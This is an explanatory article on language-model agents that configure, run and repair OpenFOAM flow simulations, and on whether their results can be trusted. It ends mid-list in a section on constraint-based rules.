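# Language-model agents and flow solvers: how autonomous simulation works and when its results can be trusted

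## What a flow simulation involves and where a language model enters

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) uses computers to calculate how liquids and gases move. Engineers use it to estimate the lift of a wing, the wind load on a building or the spread of a pollutant, often for unbuilt designs. The program that does the calculation, called a solver, requires a complete description of the problem: the shape, the fluid, what happens at the edges of the region, and how finely to compute. Writing that description takes training, and small mistakes in it commonly stop the run. In the past few years, researchers have connected language models to solvers so that a person can ask for a simulation in ordinary words and the model writes the description, starts the solver and deals with the errors.

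### From conservation laws to algebra

The equations of fluid motion are budgets. Apsley's university lecture slides, *Computational Fluid Dynamics*, use the same budget for anything a flow carries. For any fixed region, the rate at which the amount inside changes, plus the net rate of outflow through the boundary, equals the rate at which sources inside the region create it.

Nothing creates mass, so for mass the source is zero:

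∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

Here ρ is density, u is velocity and t is time. The symbol ∇· is the divergence, which CFD Direct's *What is conservation of mass?* explains as the flux out of a small closed surface per unit of volume. (CFD Direct is a company whose staff help maintain OpenFOAM, the simulation software that most of the agents use.) In slow-moving air the density hardly varies, and the equation simplifies to ∇·u = 0, which means that as much air enters any region as leaves it. Engineers call such a flow incompressible.

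For momentum the source is force. The momentum in a region changes because fluid carries some across the boundary and because forces act on what is inside. NPTEL's *Lecture 6*, from an Indian programme of online university courses, derives the equation in this form, with v for the velocity:

∂(ρu)/∂t + ∇·(ρuu) = ∇·τ + ρb

The stress τ combines the pressure and friction that the surrounding fluid exerts, and b is any force per unit mass that acts at a distance, such as gravity. Writing τ in terms of pressure and viscosity gives the Navier–Stokes equations. In the second term, velocity is multiplied by itself. This is a large part of why no formula gives the flow around even an ordinary shape such as a wing, and why people compute it numerically instead.

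The finite volume method does this by dividing the region into a mesh of small cells and applying the budget to each one. CFD Direct's *The finite volume concept* traces the idea to Brian Spalding, who in 1967 pictured a flow as a set of tanks connected by tubes. Whatever leaves one tank through a tube arrives in the next, so the method loses no mass between cells. For a steady flow in two dimensions, the mass budget of a rectangular cell requires that the outflow on the east side minus the inflow on the west, plus the outflow on the north minus the inflow on the south, equal zero. Each cell contributes an equation like this, linking its values to those of its neighbours. The OpenFOAM documentation writes these equations together as Ax = b, where x lists the unknown values, one for each cell, and the matrix A and the vector b come from the mesh, the boundary conditions and the user's choice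 of schemes.

A discretisation scheme is a rule for turning a term of the equations into arithmetic on cell values. For example, a cell's budget requires the velocity at each face, but the program stores velocity only at cell centres. Suppose air flows from a cell where its speed is 10 metres per second into one where it is 6. A linear scheme takes 8 at a face halfway between them, while an upwind scheme takes 10, the value in the cell the air comes from. According to CFD Direct's *What are the settings in the OpenFOAM fvSchemes file?*, linear interpolation is second-order accurate (halving the cell size cuts the error to roughly a quarter) but unbounded, meaning that it can produce values higher or lower than any that should occur. Upwind is bounded but only first-order, and generally too inaccurate for velocity. Much of the skill in CFD lies in compromising between the two, and a beginner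 who picks the more stable scheme to stop crashes may get a less accurate answer.

Since A depends on the velocity, the solver has to guess, solve, update and repeat. The residual measures how far the current values are from satisfying the algebraic equations. Falling residuals are the usual sign that a run is settling down, but they relate only to the equations on that mesh, so even a very coarse mesh can have excellent residuals. The NPARC Alliance, a partnership around NASA, publishes a *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* for CFD users that separates iterative convergence from grid convergence. Iterative convergence means that repeated solving brings the result to a fixed value, and grid convergence means that smaller cells and time steps bring it towards the solution of the original equations.

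If the flow changes with time, the solver advances in time steps. The Courant number measures the size of a step by how many cells the fluid crosses in it, and equals the flow speed times the time step divided by the cell width. Explicit methods compute each new state directly from the old one and typically become unstable when the Courant number is much above one. Implicit methods solve a system of equations at every step and remain stable with longer steps, with some loss of accuracy. For a steady flow, the user can set the time derivatives to zero, and the "time" in the output then only counts iterations.

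The same equations govern air around a wing and water in a pipe. Much of the difference between the two comes from the boundary conditions, which are the values, or rates of change, that the user prescribes at inlets, outlets and walls. Fast flows also break up into eddies, the smallest of which are far too small for a practical mesh to capture. Most industrial simulations therefore compute an averaged flow and add a turbulence model, a set of equations that estimates how the eddies affect that flow, often by treating them as extra viscosity. Whether turbulence matters depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity (its viscosity divided by its density).

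### An OpenFOAM case for a wing section

OpenFOAM is a free, open-source collection of solvers and supporting programs. Each simulation is set up as a directory of text files, called a case. CFD Direct's *What are the case configuration files in OpenFOAM?* describes its three parts: `constant` holds the mesh and the physical properties, `system` holds the settings for the solution procedure, and a directory named after the starting time, usually `0`, holds the initial and boundary values of each field.

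The OpenFOAM documentation includes a worked case for the NACA 0012, a symmetric wing section that aerodynamicists have measured for decades. The section is one metre from front to back (the chord), the air moves at about 51.5 metres per second, and the Reynolds number is about six million. The air speed is 15 per cent of the speed of sound, which is low enough to treat the flow as incompressible. The main files in the case have the following roles.

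| File | What it fixes | In the wing case |
|---|---|---|
| `0/U` | Velocity, at the start and at each boundary | 51.48 m/s far from the wing, zero on its surface |
| `0/p` | Pressure | Zero far away, as a reference level |
| `0/nut`, `0/nuTilda` | Turbulence quantities | About one and four times the air's own viscosity far away, zero on the surface |
| `constant/polyMesh` | The cells and the names of the boundaries | About 230,000 cells in a domain roughly a kilometre across |
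| `constant/transportProperties` | Viscosity | 8.58 × 10⁻⁶ m²/s |
| `constant/turbulenceProperties` | Turbulence model | Spalart–Allmaras, which adds one equation |
| `system/controlDict` | Solver, start and end, time step, output | `simpleFoam`, for steady incompressible flow |
| `system/fvSchemes` | Discretisation schemes | Steady state; a second-order upwind scheme for velocity |
| `system/fvSolution` | Algebraic solvers and tolerances | Each linear solve stops at 1 per cent of its initial residual |

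The user sets the angle at which the wing meets the air by tilting the wind, not through a separate setting, and the mesh stays the same for every angle. At 0 degrees the velocity in `0/U` is (51.4815, 0, 0). At 10 degrees it is (50.6994, 0, 8.9397), and at 15 degrees (49.7273, 0, 13.3244). If the case also computes lift and drag during the run, `controlDict` usually contains the directions in which to measure them, and these have to tilt by the same angle. If the user changes the wind but not these directions, the run still completes normally, but the values it reports as lift and drag are each a mixture of the two.

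A case has many dependencies of this sort. Every boundary in the mesh needs an entry under the same name in every field file. The turbulence model in `constant` determines which files `0` must contain. If the k–ω model replaces Spalart–Allmaras, the case needs files for k and ω, schemes for transporting both, and a linear solver for each. Even the file names depend on the version. The wing tutorial in *Pre-Processing*, from the German university institute IMFD, has `transportProperties` and `turbulenceProperties`, while the CFD Direct guide has `physicalProperties` and `momentumTransport`.

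The change from incompressible to compressible flow probably has the widest consequences. Suppose the same wing moves at 250 metres per second, nearly three quarters of the speed of sound. Density now varies noticeably around it, and `simpleFoam` is the wrong solver. A compressible solver calculates density from pressure and temperature, so the case needs a temperature field and a file of thermodynamic data, neither of which the slow case had. The values in the old pressure file also change meaning. According to the manual of DAFoam, a design-optimisation package for OpenFOAM, `simpleFoam` takes kinematic pressure, which is pressure divided by density, in m²/s². Only differences in it matter, so zero is a good value far from the wing. A compressible solver uses absolute pressure in pascals, where zero means a vacuum. Some boundary conditions keep their name but need different inputs. One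 example, from *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), is `totalPressure`, which needs only a relative pressure at an incompressible inlet but needs an absolute pressure and thermodynamic coefficients, such as the ratio of specific heats, at a compressible one.

Many mistakes stop an OpenFOAM run, which helps the user. Fan and colleagues describe OpenFOAM as so strict that one syntax error or one mismatch between scheme and boundary condition makes the simulation fail. A missing temperature file stops the run at once, and so does a pressure in the wrong units, because OpenFOAM checks dimensions. But it can't detect a wrong number in the right units, such as an unintended viscosity in a file copied from elsewhere.

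### Text files, tools and agents

OpenFOAM suits language models because its cases are plain text files of keywords and values, which the user processes by typing commands. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, observe that programmers build and debug software in the same way, and companies had already developed capable agents for that work. When an OpenFOAM run fails, the offending file and keyword typically appear in the log. The software is also free, so researchers can run it thousands of times and publish the cases. People find it more awkward to use. Fan and colleagues contrast OpenFOAM, which has no graphical interface of its own and a reputation for being hard to learn, with the commercial packages Ansys Fluent and Siemens Star-CCM+, which have graphical interfaces and integrated meshing tools.

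OpenFOAM also comes with about 400 working tutorial cases. Human users already learn by searching them. CFD Direct recommends looking up the schemes in relevant tutorials and supplies a command, `foamSearch`, that lists every value the tutorials give to a setting. However, Fan and colleagues note that no tutorial combines `rhoCentralFoam`, a solver for high-speed compressible flow, with certain turbulence models, so anyone who needs that combination must work out the settings from principles or from several partial examples.

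An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. To act, the model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that names an action and its details, such as reading `0/U`, replacing a line in it or running `simpleFoam`. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action if its permissions allow and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next call. In the set-up that Xiao and colleagues use, the loop ends when the model gives a reply that contains no tool call, so the model's output determines when the work is finished unless the harness has a built-in check.

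Retrieval fetches stored material, such as a tutorial or a rule, and places it in the model's input before the model writes. It can work by exact match, for instance by listing all tutorials that contain the word `simpleFoam`, or by similarity, where a program converts passages of text into lists of numbers and picks those closest to the request. Either way, the model starts from a working case and doesn't have to invent a hundred settings, but that case was set up for a different problem. For example, according to the course notes *FOAMY Lectures*, the air in OpenFOAM's own wing tutorial moves at 26 metres per second, and a copy of the tutorial keeps that speed until the agent changes it.

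### Verification, validation and the question before both

Engineers judge whether to trust a simulation partly through verification, the standard term for checking its mathematics. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, divides verification into two parts. Code verification checks that the program implements its equations correctly, by running it on a problem with a known solution and seeing whether the error shrinks at the expected rate on finer meshes. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result whose exact value is unknown, commonly by repeating the run with smaller cells or shorter time steps. Users of an established solver can rely on its developers for much of the code verification, but solution verification has to be repeated for each new problem.

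None of this shows whether the simulation matches the real world. The *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations*, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) in 1998, states in its abstract that verification compares the simulation with the conceptual model and leaves the relation to the real world to validation. The guide defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model." For the wing, this means comparing the computed lift, drag and surface pressure with measurements, and the OpenFOAM documentation cites experiments published in 1970 and 1988 for this comparison. A rough estimate of lift may need only loose agreement, but a decision that depends on small differences in drag needs much closer agreement.

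The NPARC Alliance's *Validation Assessment* points out that nobody can validate a whole code, only its use for a range of flows with experimental data. Anything beyond that range is prediction. The same page lists turbulence models among the most uncertain parts of a simulation and suggests running several to see how much the result changes. Most people who ask for a simulation want to know about a flow nobody has measured, so they are usually asking for a prediction. Their confidence in it has to come from how closely that flow resembles others for which the model has given good results.

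Both procedures assume that the case describes the problem someone meant to solve. Refining the mesh of a case with the wrong wind angle only gives a more accurate answer for the wrong angle, although some engineering treatments do include checking the input data in solution verification. An engineer who writes the case by hand knows what problem is intended and can at least notice when the inputs don't match it. With an agent, the user describes the problem in a sentence or two, and the language model supplies everything left out. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) uses the term intent fidelity for agreement between the problem in the input files and the problem intended. The comparison covers the governing equations, the boundary and initial conditions, the coefficients, and whether the flow is steady or changes in time.

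The wing example shows that a mismatch between the request and the case can pass several checks. Suppose the user wants the same section at the same Reynolds number and in the same air, but with a chord of ten centimetres. To keep the Reynolds number at six million, the air has to move ten times as fast, at about 515 metres per second, or one and a half times the speed of sound. If an agent copies the incompressible case, scales down the mesh and raises the speed, the run will still finish. The equations in `simpleFoam` contain no speed of sound, so the lift coefficient (lift scaled by wing size, air density and the square of the speed) is the same as for the large, slow wing. The residuals fall, and a finer mesh confirms the value. The result also agrees with the published measurements at that Reynolds number, because those were made in slow air too. The mistake shows up only when someone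 compares the case with the request and asks whether an incompressible solver is suitable.

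## How agents are connected to solvers

Most systems that connect a language model to a flow solver run much the same loop. *Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) gives it as an algorithm. The system turns the request into a plan, a mesh and a set of input files, then runs the case. If the solver finishes, the loop returns those files and stops. If the run fails, a program extracts the errors from the log, the model proposes changes, and the program applies them and runs the case again. If the loop reaches the user's limit on attempts, it returns the last version. The loop only checks that the solver ran without an error, so it stops at the first version that runs, even if that isn't the case the user asked for.

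In Foam-Agent, the language model and ordinary code divide the work as follows.

| Step | Language model | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Classifies the flow and extracts the stated values | Checks that the reply has the required fields |
| Choose solver and models | Picks them, with similar tutorials as a guide | Searches the tutorial library |
| Build the mesh | Writes a mesh description or a meshing script | Generates the cells and converts their format |
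| Write the files | Writes the content of each file | Fixes the order and passes on the earlier files |
| Run | Writes the script of commands | Executes it and saves the output |
| Read the log | Works out the cause of the failure | Finds error messages by matching patterns |
| Repair | Proposes edits | Applies them and counts the attempts |
| Extract results | Writes a plotting script | Runs it and saves the image |

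### From a sentence to a list of files

Users leave most of a case unspecified. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested *MetaOpenFOAM*, an early and much-copied system, on requests modelled on how people write. One request was for the flow in a closed box whose lid slides at 1 metre per second, and it did not include the size, viscosity, mesh or time step.

Systems differ in how openly they fill such gaps. CFDagent (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the team's own solver, asks for the missing values one at a time. It suggests defaults, such as a Courant number of 0.8, and reads back a summary for the user to confirm. ChatCFD (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also accepts a research article. The model lists the simulations in the article, and the user picks one. MetaOpenFOAM goes straight from the request to planning, and the user finds the assumed values only by opening the files.

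The model then condenses the request into a short record. In *SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the record contains a case name, a field such as incompressible flow, a solver, a problem type and a description of the solver. The program uses the record to search for similar tutorials, so if the model picks the wrong solver here, the program will probably start from the wrong case too.

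Once the solver and turbulence model are chosen, ordinary code can look up most of the file list. ChatCFD uses a database, compiled from the tutorials, that lists the files each solver and turbulence model needs. If no tutorial has the requested combination, the program retrieves cases with the same solver, and the language model infers the missing files from them.

### Writing the files

MetaOpenFOAM set the pattern that most later systems follow. It gives a language model four roles, each with its own prompt. An Architect plans the files, an InputWriter writes them, a Runner executes the case and a Reviewer diagnoses failures. Before writing, the program fetches the passages from OpenFOAM's tutorials that most resemble the request. It keeps separate collections for case structure, file content and the commands that run cases.

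The next system, described in *OpenFOAMGPT* (Pandey, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses a simpler chain. A Builder plans the work with the help of retrieved tutorials, and an Executor passes the plan either to the language model or to the part that operates OpenFOAM, which has its own Interpreter, Builder and Runner. When a run fails, the program appends the error to the user's request and starts again. Using GPT-4o, the system set up all six test cases with retrieval but only the simplest one without it. The test cases and the retrieval library both came from the OpenFOAM tutorials, so the test mostly showed that the model could use an answer it had retrieved.

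The same study also tested variations of the cases, including one in which the lid of the box had to move back and forth as 5 sin(2πt/0.1). With OpenAI's o1-preview, the agent chose a boundary condition called `codedFixedValue`, which accepts C++ code, and wrote the formula into it. With GPT-4o, the agent failed at this, though it could make most changes that only replaced one number with another.

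The first of Foam-Agent's two improvements on MetaOpenFOAM's pattern is hierarchical retrieval. The program keeps four indexes (case structure, configuration details, run scripts and command documentation) and searches the one that suits the current step, so a search for a boundary condition doesn't return run scripts. It takes the five closest matches and drops those that aren't relevant.

The second is the order of writing. Foam-Agent writes `system` first, then `constant`, then `0`, then the run script, and each prompt includes all the files written so far. The prompt for the velocity file therefore already shows which turbulence model the case uses. When Yue and colleagues switched this feature off, noticeably fewer runs finished without the repair loop. With the repair loop, the difference almost disappeared, but the system needed more rounds of repair, about 1.9 per case instead of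 1.0 at the more random of two model settings. Writing the files this way therefore mainly saves time on mistakes that the repair loop would have fixed anyway.

ChatCFD relies more on fixed structure. Besides the file lists, it has databases of boundary conditions with the keywords each one requires, of physical dimensions, and of template files from the tutorials. Ordinary code reads the boundary names from the mesh and puts them into a template for each field, and the model fills in the types and values. This removes a common cause of crashes, boundary names that don't match the mesh, such as `airfoil` instead of `wing`. The dimension database deals with the pressure problem from the previous section, where the same file needs different units in compressible and incompressible flow. The model still chooses the discretisation schemes and solver tolerances itself if the request doesn't give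 them.

Fan and colleagues, whose *PhyNiKCE* checks the plan against rules before the run, object that ChatCFD works well only when a matching tutorial exists. The ChatCFD paper reports some evidence against this. ChatCFD chose a working solver for a compressible, time-varying version of a car case that was not in its database, and it added turbulence models to a dam-break case that had none. Both cases are fairly close to existing tutorials, so the objection may well hold for problems that differ more from them.

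SwarmFoam has a cleaning step, written in ordinary code, that deletes stray text language models tend to add when they write code, such as the word "bash" at the top of a file. Yang and colleagues call this stray text a significant cause of failed runs.

### Shapes and meshes

The mesh has given these systems more trouble than any other part of the case. OpenFOAM's basic meshing tool, `blockMesh`, needs a list of corner points and a list of blocks, each defined by eight corners in a set order. An empty box needs only one block, but a box with a cylinder inside needs several, with curved edges that meet exactly around the hole. The model has to work out this geometry without seeing it. When Pandey and colleagues ran their agent without retrieval, the mesh file was at fault in four of the five cases that GPT-4o failed. When they supplied the mesh file themselves, the agent with o1 could handle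 five of the six cases.

A bad mesh doesn't always stop the run. Xiao and colleagues gave a coding agent four flows past obstacles, with MiniMax-M2.1 as the language model. Two of the meshes had no proper obstacle. In a third case, the agent reused the mesh from a similar tutorial without moving the cylinder. A mesh of an empty channel is valid, so OpenFOAM reports no error. With GPT-5.2, the same agent produced usable meshes for all four flows, which suggests that much of the difficulty came from the language model rather than the agent's design. However, all four flows were two-dimensional, while most engineering shapes are three-dimensional.

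Developers have found several ways to avoid using the model for this work. In Foam-Agent, the model can write a Python script that describes the shape, and Gmsh, a separate meshing program, then generates the cells. Foam-Agent and ChatCFD also accept a finished mesh from the user, which is the safest choice for a complicated shape but requires someone to have made one already.

SwarmFoam takes a drawing as input. An agent called the Observer, which uses a model that can process images, converts the drawing into text. For a channel with a step on its floor, it recorded a length of 1,200 millimetres, a height of 200 millimetres, the position of the step, and which sides were inlet, outlet and wall. The InputWriter then worked from this description. When Yang and colleagues gave the image directly to the InputWriter instead, the average number of repair rounds more than doubled, and most attempts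 reached the limit of 20 rounds without success.

CFDagent avoids the fitted mesh altogether by using an immersed-boundary solver. The grid is a regular one that runs straight through the object, and a set of marker points represents the object's surface. The solver adds a force **f** to the equations for incompressible flow, here in dimensionless form:

∂**u**/∂t + **u**·∇**u** = −∇p + (1/Re)∇²**u** + **f**,  ∇·**u** = 0

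At each time step, the solver interpolates the fluid's velocity at every marker and calculates the force needed to make the fluid there match the surface's velocity, which is zero for an object at rest. It then spreads that force over the nearby grid points. The fluid flows around the markers as if there were a wall, and a new shape only needs new markers. The files are also simpler, with ordinary code writing the user's answers into one file of solver settings and one of boundary and initial conditions.

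The user can also generate the markers by typing a word. If the word is "sphere", an image generator draws a sphere, a second model turns the picture into a cloud of 4,096 points, and a third fits a closed surface to the cloud. When Xu and colleagues tested this at a Reynolds number of 100, the generated sphere had a drag coefficient of 1.11, compared with 1.12 for an imported sphere and 1.08 and 1.10 in the published results they cite.

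This works less well when the exact shape matters. A user who types "motorcycle" can't specify which motorcycle, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the generated shapes are limited in quality and hard to control. Their examples also stay at low Reynolds numbers. They simulated a human figure at a Reynolds number of 300 and had an image model render it as a diver in the ocean, but for a person in water that corresponds to a current of roughly a millimetre per second or less. At realistic speeds, the layer of slowed fluid next to the skin becomes very thin, and a grid that doesn't follow the surface needs far more cells to capture it.

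### Running the case and repairing it

The Runner is ordinary code that runs the case by executing a script. The script calls the meshing tool, the solver and any other programs in order, and the Runner saves what each one prints. For large cases, Foam-Agent also writes the job script for a computing cluster, submits it and waits for the job to finish.

Xiao and colleagues report a typical repair. Their agent had set up a case for `rhoCentralFoam`, the high-speed compressible solver, and the run stopped at launch. The log reported an unknown mixture type, `perfectGas`, and listed `pureMixture` as the supported option. The fault was in `constant/thermophysicalProperties`, the file that describes the gas, and the repair changed one word:

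```
mixture    perfectGas;      // before
mixture    pureMixture;     // after
```

OpenFOAM has a `perfectGas` keyword, but it belongs in the equation-of-state entry of the same file. The model had probably mixed up the two entries. After the edit, the solver started. This repair took very little knowledge of fluid mechanics, because the log contained both the fault and the permitted alternative. The same agent had much more trouble with cases that started properly and then became unstable. In such cases, the log shows only that the numbers have grown out of control. In early attempts to simulate high-speed combustion, editing the files in response to the log often didn't produce a stable run.

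Even for simple faults, the error message doesn't always identify the right file. If two quantities in an equation have incompatible units, the error appears where the solver combines them, but the mistake may be in the file that defines either one. ChatCFD therefore treats finding the faulty file as a separate task. A fast model, DeepSeek-V3, lists the files that might be wrong, and a slower model with stronger reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, compares them with tutorial files and selects one to correct. When Fan and colleagues removed this step and gave the model only the error message, ChatCFD's performance fell more than when they removed any other component.

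One fault can also cause many errors. MetaOpenFOAM and Foam-Agent collect all the error messages and ask the model to address them together, while SwarmFoam handles only the first, assuming that it may have caused the rest. In a simulation of a burning methane jet, the first error was that `system/fvSolution` lacked the `rhoFinal` entry, which sets how accurately to solve for density in the last pass of each time step. The InputWriter added the entry and the Runner ran the simulation again. Handling one error at a time can take more rounds, but each round rewrites fewer files. On ten text-only cases with the same language model, SwarmFoam completed about as many as Foam-Agent and processed 84 per cent less text.

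Without a memory, an agent can repeat the same failed repair many times. Foam-Agent stores each earlier version of the files with the errors it produced. ChatCFD keeps a similar record and, when an error persists, has the model write a short note about what it overlooked and what to try next. Later prompts include these notes. Even so, in tests by Fan and colleagues, Foam-Agent could make up to 49 attempts but seldom solved a case after about the 25th, and ChatCFD seldom did so after about the 22nd.

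Much of what these systems achieve depends on the repair loop. Foam-Agent and SwarmFoam both completed far fewer cases when their developers switched the loop off. But these tests counted finished runs, and the loop responds only to problems that prevent a run from finishing.

### Getting numbers and pictures out

After a successful run, most systems have the model write a Python script for ParaView, a program that displays flow fields. If the script crashes, the model corrects it and runs it again, as it does with the simulation. *MetaOpenFOAM 2.0* (2025) added this stage to the original MetaOpenFOAM, which focused on getting the case to run.

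CFDagent comes with analysis scripts that people wrote in advance, and the model only adjusts their parameters. For a quantity such as the drag coefficient, this seems safer than having the model write the calculation each time. The coefficient is the drag force divided by ½ρU²S, where ρ is the fluid's density, U is the speed of the oncoming flow and S is a reference area. A model that rewrites the calculation can choose a different area, which changes the answer without any sign of an error.

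ChatCFD also writes a summary, which covers the set-up rather than the flow. It describes the physical problem, the special settings and the contents of the main files. A user could check the set-up by comparing the summary with the original request, provided that the summary matches the files.

### A purpose-built team or a general coding agent

Chen and colleagues divided the work among several roles because they thought a single language model couldn't write as much interdependent text as a CFD case requires. That was a reasonable view of the models of 2024. Narrow roles also keep each prompt short, let one model call check the output of another, and allow a mix of models, as in ChatCFD, where the cheaper one does the routine edits. Because ordinary code sets the order of the steps, the model can't skip one. OpenFOAMGPT began with a simpler design and moved to a team of specialised agents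 in its second version.

Xiao and colleagues reply that someone has to install, connect and maintain all of this, and that this work offsets part of the effort saved. For example, SwarmFoam's tutorial library contains 3,727 configuration files from OpenFOAM version 9, while MetaOpenFOAM uses version 10 and ChatCFD uses v2406. File names depend on the version, so a library for one version can mislead the model about another. Xiao and colleagues also point out that engineers rarely work in a single pass. They look at the mesh and the first moments of the flow, and adjust the case before starting a full run.

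Their alternative is to take a general coding agent, in this case the open-source OpenCode, and replace its standing instructions. The new instructions amount to a recipe:

1. Work out the physics, solver and boundary conditions from the request, and list any assumptions before running.
2. Search the tutorials on the machine for one to three close matches, and choose one as the baseline.
3. Copy it and change only what the request requires.
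4. Build the mesh and run OpenFOAM's mesh checker, then run the solver to the requested end time.
5. If something fails, find the first error, make the smallest fix that will correct it, and rerun from that stage.
6. Confirm that the run reached the end time, and report the baseline, the changes and the repairs.

The agent needs no special library because it searches the tutorials, which always match the installed version, with ordinary text-search commands. Xiao and colleagues used the agent with versions 7 and 10. On nine tasks close to existing tutorials, it read more, wrote less and finished more runs with the recipe than with OpenCode's default instructions. But the recipe's emphasis on small changes can lead to errors such as the misplaced cylinder. The recipe mattered less with GPT-5.2. The agent completed all four obstacle cases under either set of instructions, although the recipe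 gave better first meshes for two.

FlamePilot, from the same group, applies the idea to combustion research (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards LLM-enabled autonomous combustion research*). It uses a single agent with a few small tools for reading, writing and searching files and for running commands. When the agent needs specialised knowledge, it loads "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts. One skill covers OpenFOAM, another covers DeepFlame, a combustion code derived from OpenFOAM, and a third covers how to extract simulation settings from a scientific paper.

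In the FlamePilot paper's main example, a researcher gave FlamePilot a paper about a burner and asked it to reproduce the baseline simulation. The first results differed considerably from the measurements. FlamePilot proposed improvements from other papers, and the researcher chose to adjust a constant in the turbulence model and test several levels of turbulence at the inlet. The researcher also refined the mesh by hand. FlamePilot then ran the simulations and plotted the results, which agreed much better with the measurements. The whole process took a few hours. However, adjusting a model until it fits the measurements is calibration, so we can't infer from the agreement how well the same settings would predict a different burner.

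It is hard to tell from the published comparisons which design is better. Xiao and colleagues report that FlamePilot outperformed MetaOpenFOAM and Foam-Agent on a shared set of test cases, but they took the other systems' scores from an earlier study, so some of the difference may come from the language model. The results with GPT-5.2 suggest that better models reduce the need for elaborate roles. The knowledge of OpenFOAM that the teams' developers collected probably remains valuable, and newer work tries to separate it from any particular system. In *EasyFoam*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) put this knowledge into skills that they revise with evidence from completed runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) adds thin adapters for several simulators to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

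### Connecting to commercial software

Other agents can now use Foam-Agent as a set of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering a program's functions to a language model. An MCP server lists its functions with their inputs and outputs, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them. Foam-Agent offers eleven functions, including `generate_mesh`, `run_simulation` and `apply_fix`. Claude Code, for example, can call the meshing function without using the rest of the system. Because a simulation can last for hours, `run_simulation` immediately returns a job number, and the agent calls another function to check whether the job has finished. CFD-copilot, another OpenFOAM system, also connects its post-processing tools through MCP, according to *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026).

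The protocol matters more for commercial packages, where the user normally works through a graphical interface and the agent may have no text files to edit. Ansys has released an MCP server for its flow solver CFX. Its entry in the online directory Glama, *Ansys CFX-MCP*, lists functions for setting up a case, running the solver and processing the results, and gives a sample request for flow over a NACA 0012 airfoil. The Swiss company Neural Concept announced a broader product, *MCP Bridge*, in October 2026. The press release lists connectors for the design programs CATIA and NX, the meshing and model-preparation programs ANSA and HyperMesh, and Abaqus, which engineers use mainly for structures, not flow. The company says agents do the hands-on steps while engineers set the goal and validate the results.

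MCP standardises how an agent calls a function, but the vendor decides what the function does and returns. An agent working on an OpenFOAM case can open any file to check the viscosity or the reference pressure, but in a commercial package it can check them only if the vendor has provided a function that returns them.

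## Adding explicit rules to the language model

In most of the systems described so far, the language model makes the main choices in a case and ordinary code carries them out. Some developers have moved some of those choices into explicit rules, which a program applies the same way every time. They call the combination neurosymbolic, where "neuro" refers to the neural network inside the language model and "symbolic" refers to the rules.

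### What counts as neurosymbolic

People use the word "neuro-symbolic" loosely. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call the field a "broad church". Saker, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, note that "symbolic" can mean any explicit manipulation of symbols or, more narrowly, formal logic. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page describes the subject as equipping language models with formal reasoning tools. The computer scientist Henry Kautz listed six ways to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. In one of them, according to Arizona State University's *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022), a symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine, as in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In an OpenFOAM agent, the neural network calls a conventional program instead.

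The strictest definition is mathematical. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, require a logical part and a belief part, and multiply them. When there are only finitely many possibilities, their formula becomes a sum:

F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

Here φ is a rule and ω is one possible choice of values. In the simplest case, l is 1 if the choice satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the model's degree of belief in that choice. Suppose a model gives `simpleFoam` a probability of 0.6, `rhoCentralFoam` 0.3 and `sonicFoam` 0.1, and the rule is that the solver must handle compressible flow. `simpleFoam` handles only incompressible flow, so its term is zero and the sum is 0.4, which is the share of the model's belief that lies in permitted choices. If the model commits to a single choice, the calculation just checks whether that choice satisfies the rule.

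Calling a flow solver shouldn't be enough to make an agent neurosymbolic, because every agent in the previous section would then qualify and the term wouldn't distinguish among them. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, pairs language models with solvers that do exact reasoning. Given a set of rules, these solvers can determine whether any choice of values satisfies all of them. By contrast, a flow solver calculates velocities and pressures for the case it receives, even the small wing at one and a half times the speed of sound, where `simpleFoam` treats the flow as incompressible. OpenFOAM applies some rules of its own, such as the check on units, but they reject only cases it can't process.

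It is more useful to ask whether explicit rules limit what the model proposes or what happens to the proposal. Rules that select what the model reads before it writes are much weaker than rules that reject or replace what it has written, because the model can depart from an example it has read but cannot bypass a program that rejects its file.

### Expert systems and constraints

Engineers were writing their knowledge down as rules long before language models existed. An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge as if–then rules, such as "if the solver is compressible, the case needs a temperature file", and applies them to the facts of a problem. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center explored expert systems for CFD in the 1980s, including for dividing the space around an aircraft into blocks for meshing.

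Symbolic systems of this kind were an early leading approach in AI, but according to Scientific American, more flexible neural networks far outpaced them in the early 2010s. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the symbolic approach as brittle when information is incomplete and notes that the computation can become intractable in complex settings. Brittleness is a serious problem for simulation requests, which usually leave out most of what a case needs. A language model can fill the gaps, and Fan and colleagues present PhyNiKCE as a modernised expert system that uses one to do this.

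They treat the set-up of a simulation as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem consists of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can go together. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain without breaking a constraint. A small version for OpenFOAM could have three variables:

- solver: `simpleFoam`, `rhoCentralFoam` or `sonicFoam`
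- turbulence model: Spalart–Allmaras, k–ε or k–ω SST
- compressibility: incompressible or compressible

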